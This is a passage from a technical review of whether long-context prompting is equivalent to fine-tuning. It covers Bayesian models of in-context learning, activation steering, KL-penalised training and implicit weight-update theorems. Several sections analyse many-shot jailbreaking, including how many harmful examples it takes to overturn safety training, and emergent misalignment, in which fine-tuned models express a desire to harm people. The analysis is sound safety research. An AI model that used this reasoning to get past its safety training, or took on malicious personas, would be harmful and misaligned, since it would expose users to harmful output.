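Arora and colleagues first trained small transformers on text from five artificial sources, then fine-tuned them on text from only one. A little fine-tuning changed the priors a great deal but left the models' knowledge of the other four sources intact, so shots could still bring those patterns back. With enough fine-tuning, the fitted P⁺ for those four also fell, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before the patterns stayed suppressed. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response of a pair over the other. DPO lowered the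 fitted probabilities for every source, including the favoured one, and every formula fitted worse as they applied more of it.

They then compared the original Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning had lowered the prior on harmful answers and on three dark personality traits, but with enough shots the posterior still rose to its maximum. They concluded that instruction tuning changes only the prior, not the model's knowledge of the task, perhaps because it uses so little computation compared with the original training.

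Their own fitted constants suggest that more had changed:

| Behaviour | K, original | K, instruction-tuned | P⁺, original | P⁺, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

(The ranges cover the trait and its opposite.)

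For harmful answers, the ceiling dropped from 0.85 to 0.39, whereas a change in the prior alone would have left it at 0.85. For the traits, K fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.2 while the ceiling rose. None of these numbers is strong evidence by itself, because K alone does not determine R, and the tuned model's typical fit error was 19% of the average value on harmful answers, compared with about 2% on the traits. Even taken together, though, the numbers do not support the claim that only the prior changed.

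The Bayesian formula's fit is also weak evidence that models are Bayesian. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the typical error was 16.3% for the Bayesian formula, 16.8% for the power law, 16.4% for its bounded version and 16.0% for a logistic curve. The Bayesian formula extrapolated better on the artificial data. When the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, its error was 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the power law and 11.4% for the bounded version. When they fitted the first half of the curve instead, it kept that advantage only for the smallest model. Arora and colleagues accept that they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because other formulas fit equally well.

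### Steering as a change of prior

If training sets the prior and shots supply the evidence, an intervention that moves only the prior should shift the curve sideways without changing its shape. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this without fine-tuning by using activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. To find the vector for a trait, they took the average activation on examples that show the trait and subtracted the average on examples that do not.

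Their argument that steering acts on the prior starts from an assumption about how models store concepts. Suppose each concept corresponds to a direction d in the space of activations, and a simple logistic classifier can read off the concept from how far the activations extend along d. Adding m · d then changes the log odds of the concept by a · m, where a depends on the length of d. The change is the same whatever the prompt contains. In Bayes' theorem, the prior is the term that does not depend on the evidence, so this is where they put steering:

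log odds = a·m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

N is the number of shots, m is the steering strength, b is the log of the prior odds without steering, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The exponent lets later shots count for less than earlier ones.

Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they used 1,000 statements such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want" and asked the model whether it would say each one. The answer that fit the persona was yes for half the statements and no for the other half, so a model could not succeed by always giving the same answer. They varied the number of shots from 0 to 128 and used 33 steering strengths, with 100 random prompts for each combination.

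On Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The formula also gives the number of shots at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

The predicted crossover points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97. Near the crossover, a small change in either the steering or the number of shots could flip the model's behaviour. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B were similar. Llama 3.1 70B also fitted the formula well, but it took on the personas after only a few shots. Another test used no persona and required the model to learn scrambled sentiment labels for financial news. The correlation there was 0.96, though the model needed many more shots.

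The results clearly support additivity within a moderate range, where steering and shots contribute separately to the log odds and one can replace the other. They are weaker evidence for Bayesian updating in particular, because the formula is a logistic regression with two inputs, and any mechanism that adds up influences towards "yes" and "no" would fit it. Outside the moderate range, strong steering drove the answers towards 50%, even with many shots in the prompt. In one small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Steering is also not automatically equivalent to fine-tuning, which can change γ and α as well as b, whereas steering is assumed to leave γ and α fixed.

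### What a power law needs beyond two hypotheses

With two hypotheses and a constant R, the log odds rise along a straight line as shots accumulate. Converting log odds to a probability gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds))

which is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The probability stays near zero while the evidence is paying off the prior, rises quickly around even odds, and then flattens near one. In the worked example it goes from 10% to 90% within about 46 shots, after more than 100 with almost no visible effect. A test with too few shots can therefore miss the behaviour altogether.

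Here, once the odds are well past even, the NLL of the demonstrated response shrinks by a constant factor with every shot, rather than following the power law that Anil and colleagues measured. In the worked example, it drops from about 0.09 at 170 shots to less than 10⁻⁸ at 340. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the number of shots reduces the NLL by only 29%.

Bayesian updating can produce a power law if later shots count for less, but the log odds must then grow with the logarithm of the number of shots, N. The hundredth shot must count as only a hundredth as much evidence as the first. Bigelow and colleagues' formula discounts later shots less than this. They based the discount on power laws that others had measured and did not derive it from Bayes' theorem. Their formula also fails to reproduce those power laws, because for any α between 0 and 1 the predicted NLL eventually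 falls faster than any power of N.

A second way to get a power law is to replace the two hypotheses with a continuous range. Suppose a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely beforehand. After n heads in a row, a perfectly Bayesian learner that gives every toss its full weight assigns probability (n + 1) / (n + 2) to another head. Its NLL is therefore about 1/n, which is a power law with exponent 1.

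A third comes from averaging. Suppose each harmful request has its own R, so its NLL eventually falls exponentially at its own rate. The average over many requests then mixes fast and slow exponentials. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common bell-like curve with a long tail, the average is exactly C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α), which is the bounded power law without its floor.

These routes imply very different amounts of context for overturning training. With prior odds of one to a million, and log odds that grow as 0.5 times the logarithm of n, reaching even odds takes a trillion shots, far more than any context window can hold. If the power law comes from averaging, many individual requests may flip after a hundred shots while a few resistant ones keep the average high. A milder discount falls in between. With α at 0.5 and γ set so that prior odds of one to a million still take 145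 shots, cutting the prior odds a thousandfold adds about 181 shots instead of 72. Curves for individual requests could distinguish these cases, but the published fits use averages over many prompts.

### Training as conditioning

So far, training has only set the starting point. A converse argument treats training itself as a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model (the text predictor before any fine-tuning) as the prior. The cleanest version concerns reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. Developers commonly use this to train assistants on human preferences. If π₀ is the pretrained model, π the model in training and r(x) the reward for response x, the training maximises

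J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible model under this objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' theorem, with exp(r/β) as the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof, which takes one step. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

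J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

The result puts reward and shots on one scale. Changing the odds between two responses by a factor of 1,000 takes a reward difference of β · ln(1,000), or 6.9β, in training, or 72 shots at R = 1.1 in context. A response with zero probability under π₀ keeps zero probability, however high its reward. An absolute ban, equivalent to a reward of minus infinity, removes a response permanently. Without the penalty, the best model gives only its highest-scoring responses. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that the penalty prevents it by turning the problem into inference.

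They also point out that a developer can aim for the same π* without training. To ban swear words, the developer can fine-tune the model, or leave the weights alone and discard every output that contains one. Both methods approximate the same posterior. In this sense, changing the weights is equivalent to intervening while the model runs, though filtering outputs is quite different from adding examples to a prompt.

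Actual training fits the Bayesian account less well. Gradient steps may never reach π*, and a network with limited capacity may be unable to represent it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with simply stopping training early, so the term that gives the argument its Bayesian form may not explain the result. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view does not explain why average reward in the experiments rises roughly with the square root of the divergence from π₀. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no explicit penalty. Its objective is to match the training examples, and the pretrained model is only the starting point. In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter suggested that fine-tuning approximates Bayesian updating but usually gives each new document more weight than each document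 in the original training data. If so, a training example and a shot with the same text would not count equally.

A more basic gap is that the theorem covers only responses to the prompts on which training gave rewards. If training never included a prompt of 200 harmful examples, the theorem doesn't determine how the trained model will respond to one. Predicting that requires a view about what the model infers from its training more broadly.

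### Personas as the hypotheses

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers such a view. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters because predicting human text requires it. Developers can then get a crude assistant by prompting alone. An early method placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, which conditions the model on a document in which such an assistant speaks. In their account, post-training keeps this basic arrangement and refines the model's picture of the Assistant, the character whose lines the model is predicting.

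On one account, training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that input. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code when asked for ordinary code leads it to express a desire to harm people, because a character who slips vulnerabilities into someone's program is more likely to be malicious in other ways. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds claimed that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

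The account also explains why the same response can have different effects depending on the prompt. A model trained on insecure code does not become broadly misaligned if the training prompts explicitly ask for that code, a technique researchers call inoculation prompting. Unrequested sabotage might be 50 times more likely from a malicious character than from a helpful one, but both would write insecure code when asked, so R is close to 1. Warnings placed around a many-shot jailbreak may work in much the same way. If the prompt labels the examples as an attack, that explains why they are there, and they are no longer evidence about how the Assistant behaves.

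*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) compared a model's internal representations before and after such training and found several features that correspond to misaligned personas. The feature for a toxic persona controlled the effect most strongly. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment, as one would expect if the bad training had mainly shifted weight between existing characters.

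A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Careless programmers write far more insecure code than malicious ones do, so going by base rates, a model trained on it should stay well-meaning. Someone pointed out in reply that the training examples insert vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, and that archaic bird names surely point to the nineteenth century. The dispute over the code is about the size of R, and without an independent way to measure it, the theory explains results better than it predicts them. The critic reasonably asked for predictions made in advance.

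If the theory is right, examples in a prompt should shift the Assistant's character well beyond the demonstrated task, as training examples do, although some evidence counts against such a general shift in long conversations. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. In a shorter summary, *persona selection model*, Anthropic adds that models may become less like personas as post-training grows, and that the scale of post-training already rose substantially during 2025. Heavier post-training might also build in behaviour that no character from pretraining would show, in which case the context would have no alternative to select.

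### Where the argument can break

The first weak point in the Bayesian argument is its assumption that the model already has the right hypothesis. When Xie and colleagues gave their models prompts from unfamiliar concepts, extra examples did not help. Many-shot jailbreaking avoids this problem because pretraining data contain many examples of people insulting others and giving dangerous advice. But the model may have no such hypothesis for a company's private procedures or an invented language. It may be able to piece together a new concept from familiar parts, as Llama 3.1 8B seems to have done with the scrambled sentiment labels, but the Bayesian argument does not guarantee this. Fine-tuning can in principle create a missing hypothesis, so the symmetry between training and context fails here.

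Training can also change R. Where Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning removed the slope of the many-shot curve, the model had, in Bayesian terms, learned that bad examples in a prompt are almost no evidence of what the Assistant will do next, which puts R at about 1. So enough evidence overturns training that only lowered the prior, but need not overturn training that changed R. Discounting can have the same result without any special training. If the evidence per shot shrinks faster than 1/n, its total stays finite, and no number of shots can overturn a low enough prior.

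Finally, the model may not update consistently. If examples are independent draws from one source, a Bayesian learner must make the same prediction whatever their order. Xie and colleagues found that reordering the same four examples changed the accuracy of their small transformer by 10 to 40 percentage points. A Bayesian account can explain some of this, and the outsized effect of a refusal at the end of a prompt, if the model's prior is that speakers change over time, which makes recent text the best guide. But then older shots count for less, so adding more shots has less effect.

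Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a stricter test. Show a model the results of 50 coin tosses and ask for the probability that the next one is heads. Then let the model invent 20 more tosses, add them to the prompt, and ask again. The invented tosses contain no new information about the coin. They may push the answer up or down in any one run, but over many runs a Bayesian learner's average answer must stay the same. This is the martingale property:

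p(next result | data) = p(result k steps later | data), for every k

The tests covered Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models up to GPT-4, all old by now. After 50 real coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, violations became frequent. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 failed even on the shorter sequences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task about symptoms and diseases written in ordinary language. In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with added data than a Bayesian learner's would, so they learned less from each example.

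Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This seems right about exact inference in the models they tested, though small errors add up over a long run of data the model generates. With a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, a model has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps. Overturning training requires much less than exact inference. The log odds only have to keep rising with each shot until they pass zero, which can happen even in a model that fails every martingale test. The failures do undermine the precise arithmetic, including any forecast of how many shots it takes to overturn a given amount of training.

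Violations of the martingale property also matter in long conversations, where the model wrote much of the text. An ideal Bayesian reasoner learns nothing, on average, from reading its own guesses. A model that violates the property can drift away from its training as it rereads its own text, even without new evidence from the user.

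## Is reading a context mathematically the same as updating the weights?

The Bayesian account predicts how a model's answers should change as the context grows, but it does not describe the computation that changes them. Some researchers have proposed that reading a context amounts to a weight update. In the stronger version, attention runs gradient descent, the procedure behind fine-tuning, on the examples in the prompt. Small transformers can do this when built or trained for it, but there is little evidence that ordinary language models do. The weaker version is a theorem from 2025. For any context and query, it gives a weight change that would make the model produce the same output without the context. The theorem is correct, and later work extended it to current architectures. However, the resemblance to fine-tuning is limited, because the theorem gives a different weight change for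 every query, while fine-tuning makes one change that applies to all of them.

### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Suppose a prompt contains N example pairs, from x_1 with y_1 up to x_N with y_N, followed by a new input x. One way to predict the answer is to fit a linear model W to the examples by minimising the average squared error:

L(W) = (1/2N) · Σ |W·x_i − y_i|²

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes W by

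ΔW = −(η/N) · Σ (W·x_i − y_i) · x_iᵀ

The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row gives a matrix. The step changes the prediction for the new input by

ΔW·x = −(η/N) · Σ (W·x_i − y_i) · (x_i·x)

Each term is now a vector multiplied by a number that measures how well x_i matches x. Attention computes the same kind of sum. Apart from a constant factor, x_i is the key, x is the query, and the error W·x_i − y_i is the value. The obstacle is the softmax, which exponentiates the match scores and divides them by their total so that the attention shares add up to one. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) removes the softmax, leaving linear attention, which multiplies each value directly by its match score. The paper then gives weight matrices with which a single linear attention layer reproduces the gradient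 step exactly.

In a small case, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), W starts at 0, and η/N is 0.2. Gradient descent gives ΔW = 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. Linear attention does the same multiplications in a different order, without computing W. It multiplies 3 by each input to get scores of 3 and 6, then returns 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small linear-attention transformers on random regression problems with ten examples each. A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step, and its weights matched the construction after a correction for harmless rescaling. Deeper stacks could improve on plain gradient descent by adjusting for the shape of the loss. The researchers expected these results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. The gradient descent here improves the small regression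 model W, which exists only implicitly in the computation, rather than the transformer's own weights.

### From regression to language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to the language model itself. Without the softmax, attention to a prompt splits into two parts:

output = W₀·q + Σ v_i · (k_i·q) = (W₀ + Σ v_i·k_iᵀ) · q

W₀ represents attention to the question's own tokens, and the sum runs over the tokens of the examples. The examples therefore have the same effect as adding the matrix Σ v_i·k_iᵀ to W₀. A linear layer trained by gradient descent also has weights of this form, with error signals in place of the v_i and past inputs in place of the k_i. Because of this similarity, Dai and colleagues called the values v_i "meta-gradients" and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

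The algebra holds for linear attention, but it does not justify calling the sum a gradient. In the regression construction, each value is the error on one example, so the sum is the gradient of a known loss. In a language model, the values are whatever the value matrix produces, and any sum of columns times rows fits the formula. Without a loss function, there is no reason to expect the resulting change to improve anything.

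The case for implicit fine-tuning rests on experiments. Dai and colleagues gave two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, up to 32 examples from each of six classification tasks. They also fine-tuned the models for a single pass on the same examples in the same order, adjusting only the key and value matrices. For each layer, they measured the cosine of the angle between the change that prompting made to the output of attention and the change that fine-tuning made. The cosine is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger, against roughly zero for random changes. Prompting also corrected more than 85% of the answers that fine-tuning corrected. That large overlap is unsurprising, because prompting was more accurate than this light fine-tuning on nearly every task.

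A re-analysis in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) undercut most of this evidence. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every vector to length one before measuring the changes. Rescaling shrinks both changed vectors along the original direction, so the two changes share a component even if they are otherwise random. Random changes of a suitable size give a cosine of 0.25, higher than either reported average. Without the rescaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102, an angle of 84 degrees.

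Deutch and colleagues then ran the comparison on a model with random weights, which cannot learn from its context. It scored at least as high as the trained model on four of the five tasks they report, so the cosine does not measure a skill that the model acquired in training. The trained model did better on a second measure, which compares changes in the attention weights. It scored 0.31 on one task, compared with 0.05 for the random model, but the random model was slightly ahead on two other tasks.

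Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural difference between reading a context and fine-tuning. When a model reads a context, the result at layer 5 depends only on layers 1 to 4. In fine-tuning, the gradient for layer 5 starts from the error at the final output and passes back through every later layer. A single pass through the model cannot give layer 5 that information, however long the prompt is. They tried a variant of gradient descent that trains each layer separately, using a prediction read directly from that layer. This raised the average cosine from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low.

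### Do pretrained models meet the assumptions?

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued that the theoretical work had shown only that some set of weights makes a transformer run gradient descent, not that pretraining on ordinary text produces such weights. The transformers in the regression experiments were trained only on regression problems, in the same format as the test, whereas language models are trained on text in which neat sequences of inputs and answers are rare.

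The hand-built weights are also much sparser than real ones. At the width of LLaMA 7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This is weaker evidence against the construction than it appears because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices have to match, and dense matrices can have sparse products. A better objection is that in GPT-J, an older open model, the ability to learn from examples stayed about the same over a stretch of training while the weights kept changing, so an explanation of that ability has to cover many different sets of weights rather than the single set given by one construction.

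The objection most relevant to long contexts is that the construction stores the factor η/N in the weights. N is the number of examples in the prompt, so the factor should change with the prompt, but the weights cannot. In the small case above, a layer with the factor fixed at 0.2 predicts 6 from two examples. If the prompt repeats those two examples ten times, the same layer predicts 60. Ordinary attention avoids this by averaging with a softmax, which the construction leaves out.

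Finally, Shen and colleagues point to the order of the examples, which doesn't affect the result of gradient descent on a whole batch. When LLaMA 7B classified news with eight examples in its prompt, its predictions varied with their order much more than when it was fine-tuned on the examples one at a time. This gap may narrow with length, since order mattered less in the long prompts that Bertsch and colleagues tested, though not on reasoning tasks. Shen and colleagues also found clear differences between the outputs of prompted and fine-tuned models, but they used at most eight examples, which is very few for fine-tuning. They conclude that equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

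### The implicit weight update

In *Learning without training* (July 2025), Dherin, Munn and colleagues obtained an exact result that keeps the softmax. They managed this by requiring only that some weight change have the same effect as the context, whether or not that change comes from gradient descent.

After attention, each transformer layer passes each vector through a feed-forward network. The network multiplies the vector by a matrix W, adds a fixed vector b (a bias), and does some further processing, written here as f. Let A(x) be the attention output for the query token x on its own, and A(C, x) the output when the context C comes before it. With the context, the layer's output is

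f(W·A(C, x) + b)

To get the same output without the context, one needs a matrix M such that

(W + M)·A(x) = W·A(C, x)

Let ΔA = A(C, x) − A(x), the change in the attention output caused by the context. Subtracting W·A(x) from both sides leaves

M·A(x) = W·ΔA

and one solution is

M = (W·ΔA) · A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

Multiplying M by A(x) confirms this. The product A(x)ᵀ·A(x) equals |A(x)|² and cancels the denominator, leaving W·ΔA. The rest of the network then receives exactly the same input as it would with the context, so it gives the same output. This requires only that A(x) is not zero.

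This proof does not use any property of attention. It works for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and for any other layer that can take a context. It also works for a network with random weights and for a context of gibberish. A model can therefore have an implicit weight update without having learned anything.

M has rank one because each of its rows is a multiple of the row A(x)ᵀ. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, 8,192 numbers are enough to specify M. M has rank one whether the context has ten tokens or a million, because it only has to produce the correct output for one vector. Its lower rank than the LoRA correction in the earlier example, which had rank 8, therefore doesn't show that a context contains less information than a small fine-tune.

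Many other matrices would work equally well, but Dherin and colleagues show that M has the smallest sum of squared entries. M also leaves the layer's response unchanged for any vector at right angles to A(x).

### A worked example

Take vectors with two entries, and let W double the second entry and leave the first alone:

W = [1 0; 0 2]

(The semicolon separates the rows.) Without the context, the attention output for the query is A(x) = (1, 0). With the context it is A(C, x) = (1, 1), so ΔA = (0, 1) and W·ΔA = (0, 2). Since |A(x)|² = 1, the update is the column (0, 2) times the row (1, 0):

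M = [0 0; 2 0]

The only non-zero entry of M is the 2 in row two, column one. The updated matrix is W + M = [1 0; 2 2], which turns (1, 0) into (1, 2). The original W also turns (1, 1) into (1, 2), so the update replaces the context for this query.

If we keep this update fixed and apply it to another query, x′, with A(x′) = (0, 1), it has no effect, because M maps (0, 1) to (0, 0). But the context may well still affect x′. If it moves the attention output for x′ from (0, 1) to (1, 1), the correct result is (1, 2), while the fixed update gives (0, 2). Getting x′ right requires a different update, [0 1; 0 0].

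Adding the two updates together gives a matrix that works for both queries, but it fails on a third, x″, whose attention output is (1, 1) with or without the context:

| Query | Attention output without context | With context | Correct result | Using the update for x | Using both updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| x′ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
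| x″ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | (2, 4) |

The context doesn't change the result for x″, but both the frozen update and the combined one do. In general, one fixed matrix can match a context exactly on as many independent queries as the vectors have entries, which is two here and 4,096 in a layer of width 4,096. Each token the model reads or writes after the context counts as a query, so a few long replies are enough to exceed the limit.

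The example also shows how little the theorem determines. For any p and q, the matrix [0 p; 2 q] gives the correct result for x. For x′, it gives (p, 2 + q), which can be any vector. Equality for one query therefore implies nothing about how the model would respond to another. Fine-tuning, by contrast, is meant to change how the model responds to new queries.

### Skip connections and current models

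A real transformer layer has skip connections, which add a step's input back to its output. The attention output therefore reaches the end of the layer by two routes:

output = A + F(W·A + b) + b′

F is the remainder of the feed-forward network and b′ is a final bias. Replacing W with W + M corrects the part inside F. But with the context removed, the first term is A(x) instead of A(C, x), so the sum is short by ΔA. Dherin and colleagues add the missing ΔA, which is (0, 1) in the worked example, to b′. This part of the update stores the context's effect on attention as a bias. Dherin and colleagues compare it to a steering vector like the ones Bigelow and colleagues used to shift a model's persona, although ΔA, unlike most steering vectors, changes with the query.

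The updates for a whole network are computed one layer at a time. Once the first layer's output is correct, the second layer receives the right input for the query token, and so on. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression problems, the intermediate outputs with and without the context agreed to about one part in a million.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result in December 2025. Their version covers any position in the text, any layer, and the arrangement of normalisation steps (which rescale the vectors) that most language models use. The general formula is

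M_i = W·(g_i − f)·fᵀ / |f|²

where f is now the vector that enters the feed-forward network for the query alone, and g_i is the vector that enters it at position i when the context is present. The output bias needs a similar correction. In five-layer transformers trained on regression with two inputs, the formula matched the real outputs at every layer.

In this version, g_i can belong to the query or to any earlier token. If it belongs to an earlier token, the update makes the layer produce that token's output when it receives the query. This is possible because a rank-one matrix can turn any non-zero vector into any other vector. So the update exists regardless of how the context relates to the query.

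Gemma and Llama, two families of open models, lack the final bias b′. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that ΔA can instead go into a set of scaling factors at the end of Gemma's feed-forward network, or into the last weight matrix of Llama's. The result also covers mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward networks for each token. It fails if the network's output passes through a normalisation step with fixed scaling factors. That step limits the output's length, so the output cannot compensate for a large enough ΔA. According to the paper, no model in use has this design.

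Tests of the formulas on Gemma 3 and Falcon 7B used short prompts, such as a request for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The weight updates were recomputed for every token of the reply to absorb the prompt and everything written so far. With 32-bit numbers, the updated Gemma model without the context chose the same next token as the original every time. With 16-bit numbers, the match fell to 87.5%, and a more careful version of the update restored it to 100%. Since the equality is a theorem, these tests measure rounding error, not whether the model learns from its context as it would from fine-tuning.

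Goldwaser and colleagues state that their formulas do not show that the model runs this learning procedure. They add that infinitely many updates would work, and that the final layer alone could in theory absorb the whole context, though rounding errors make this impractical. The researcher therefore chooses where to place the implicit update. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces one definite set of changed weights, which anyone with access can inspect.

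### Learning from one token to the next

The theorem can also produce something that resembles a training run. Applying it to the first token of the context, then to the first two, and so on, gives a series of matrices W₁, W₂, …, ending with the update for the full context. In the worked example, suppose the context has two tokens, and the first moves the attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 0.6) and the second moves it to (1, 1). The bottom-left entry of the matrix then goes from 0 to 1.2 to 2.

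Dherin and colleagues show that one can write this series as gradient descent:

W_{i+1} = W_i − h·∇L_i(W_i), with h = 1/|A(x)|²

But L_i is a linear function of the weights, chosen anew at each step so that its gradient equals that step, and it does not measure prediction error. The researchers acknowledge that any series of matrices, including a random walk, can be written in this form. In their view, what matters is the size of each step, which reflects how much one more token changes the attention output. They also recover a case of real learning, in which linear attention and suitable weights turn the procedure into a step of gradient descent on the squared error, as in the regression construction.

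When Dherin and colleagues tested ordinary attention, the steps shrank towards zero as examples accumulated. In a recurrent network the steps kept fluctuating, which they suggest is why such networks are worse at learning from context. However, steps can shrink without any learning, since a plain average also changes less with each added example, even if it is useless for the task.

The series also differs from a real training run in that every step depends on the query. A company can fine-tune a model on its dialogues without knowing what customers will ask later, but the implicit run cannot start without the question, and each new question requires a new run from the beginning. Dherin and colleagues also describe a second implicit run for the same text, which removes tokens from the start of the context one at a time and multiplies the weights at each step, whereas the first run adds to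 them.

### Comparing the implicit update with a real one

For one token of training text, the fine-tuning step for W is also a rank-one matrix:

ΔW = −η · e · a_cᵀ

Here a_c is the attention output at that token, and e is the gradient of the loss with respect to W·a_c. The row vector a_cᵀ comes from the training text, whereas the row vector in the implicit update, A(x)ᵀ, comes from the query. If a_c is (0, 1) in the worked example, fine-tuning can change only the second column of W, while the implicit update for x changes only the first, even though both come from the same text. The column vectors also differ, because e depends on how badly the model predicted the next token, and W·ΔA depends only on how the context changed the attention output.

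Real vectors overlap more than this, so the actual similarity has to be measured. Dherin and colleagues measured it in a one-layer transformer trained to solve linear regression problems from examples in its context. They computed the implicit update after each new example, and separately fine-tuned the feed-forward matrix W on the same examples, one at a time, with a tuned step size. The error on a test question fell similarly under both methods, and the two kinds of update pointed in very similar directions.

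This is the most direct evidence that an implicit update can resemble a real one, but it comes from a favourable case. The model was trained specifically to solve such problems in context, and each problem had only two inputs. The comparison also left out a model with random weights, the control that removed most of the apparent similarity in language models. Goldwaser and colleagues worked with real language models, but they compared the implicit update with the original context, not with a fine-tune on the same text. The earlier comparisons in GPT-style models were of changes in attention, and the similarity was weak.

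### Does the length of the context matter?

The derivation of M does not depend on the length of C, so the identity is as exact for a one-word prompt as for a million tokens. It therefore cannot be evidence that long contexts are special. If an implicit update were enough to make a long context equivalent to fine-tuning, every short prompt would be equivalent to fine-tuning too.

It also does not let anyone discard the context. Computing M requires A(C, x), so the model has to attend to the context first. The model never computes or stores M in normal use, and each layer would need a new M for each token of the reply. The company therefore still has to keep its 500 dialogues in the prompt.

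Longer contexts could still make the updates more alike across queries, which would be a sign of real convergence with fine-tuning, since fine-tuning produces one weight change that applies to every query. In linear attention, the examples also contribute one fixed matrix, Σ v_i·k_iᵀ, for all queries. With softmax attention, the contribution varies because each token's share of attention depends on the query. Even in the linear case, *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (2024) found that changing the existing attention weights could not in general absorb a prompt. Those weights act only on the tokens that are present, whereas the prompt's contribution is the same whichever tokens follow it, so the conversion needs an extra bias term.

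Dherin and colleagues conclude that for transformers in general, no single fixed update represents a context exactly. An approximate update may be good enough for some purposes. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) combined the updates for many tokens into one permanent patch, which did as well as the prompt on simple arithmetic but much worse at naming capital cities.

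More examples may stabilize the attention output for each query, and therefore that query's update, but this would not make the updates for different queries agree. One could test for agreement by computing the updates for many queries and measuring how well a single matrix fits them all, first with 10 shots in the context and then with 1,000. If the fit improved steadily with the number of shots, a long context would be coming to act like one change of weights, though not necessarily the change that fine-tuning on the same text would make. Innocenti and Achour compared the updates for different tokens and found a similar pattern of agreement from layer to layer, but only in their small regression models and not as a function of context length.

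## Given the same data, do context and fine-tuning learn the same thing?

The algebra cannot show whether reading a text teaches a model the same thing as training on it, so researchers give a prompted copy and a trained copy the same data and compare what they can do. The results depend on the task. The prompted copy usually works out more of what a set of facts implies, while the trained copy usually learns a pattern more precisely from hundreds of examples. As the number of examples of the pattern grows, the two copies' predictions can become less alike.

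### What a fair comparison needs

Studies of this question have often contradicted one another, partly because their comparisons were uneven. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that some studies favouring fine-tuning had used different models or different numbers of examples for the two methods, while some favouring prompting had fine-tuned for only one pass through the data, which may be too little. The paper proposes three conditions for a fair test.

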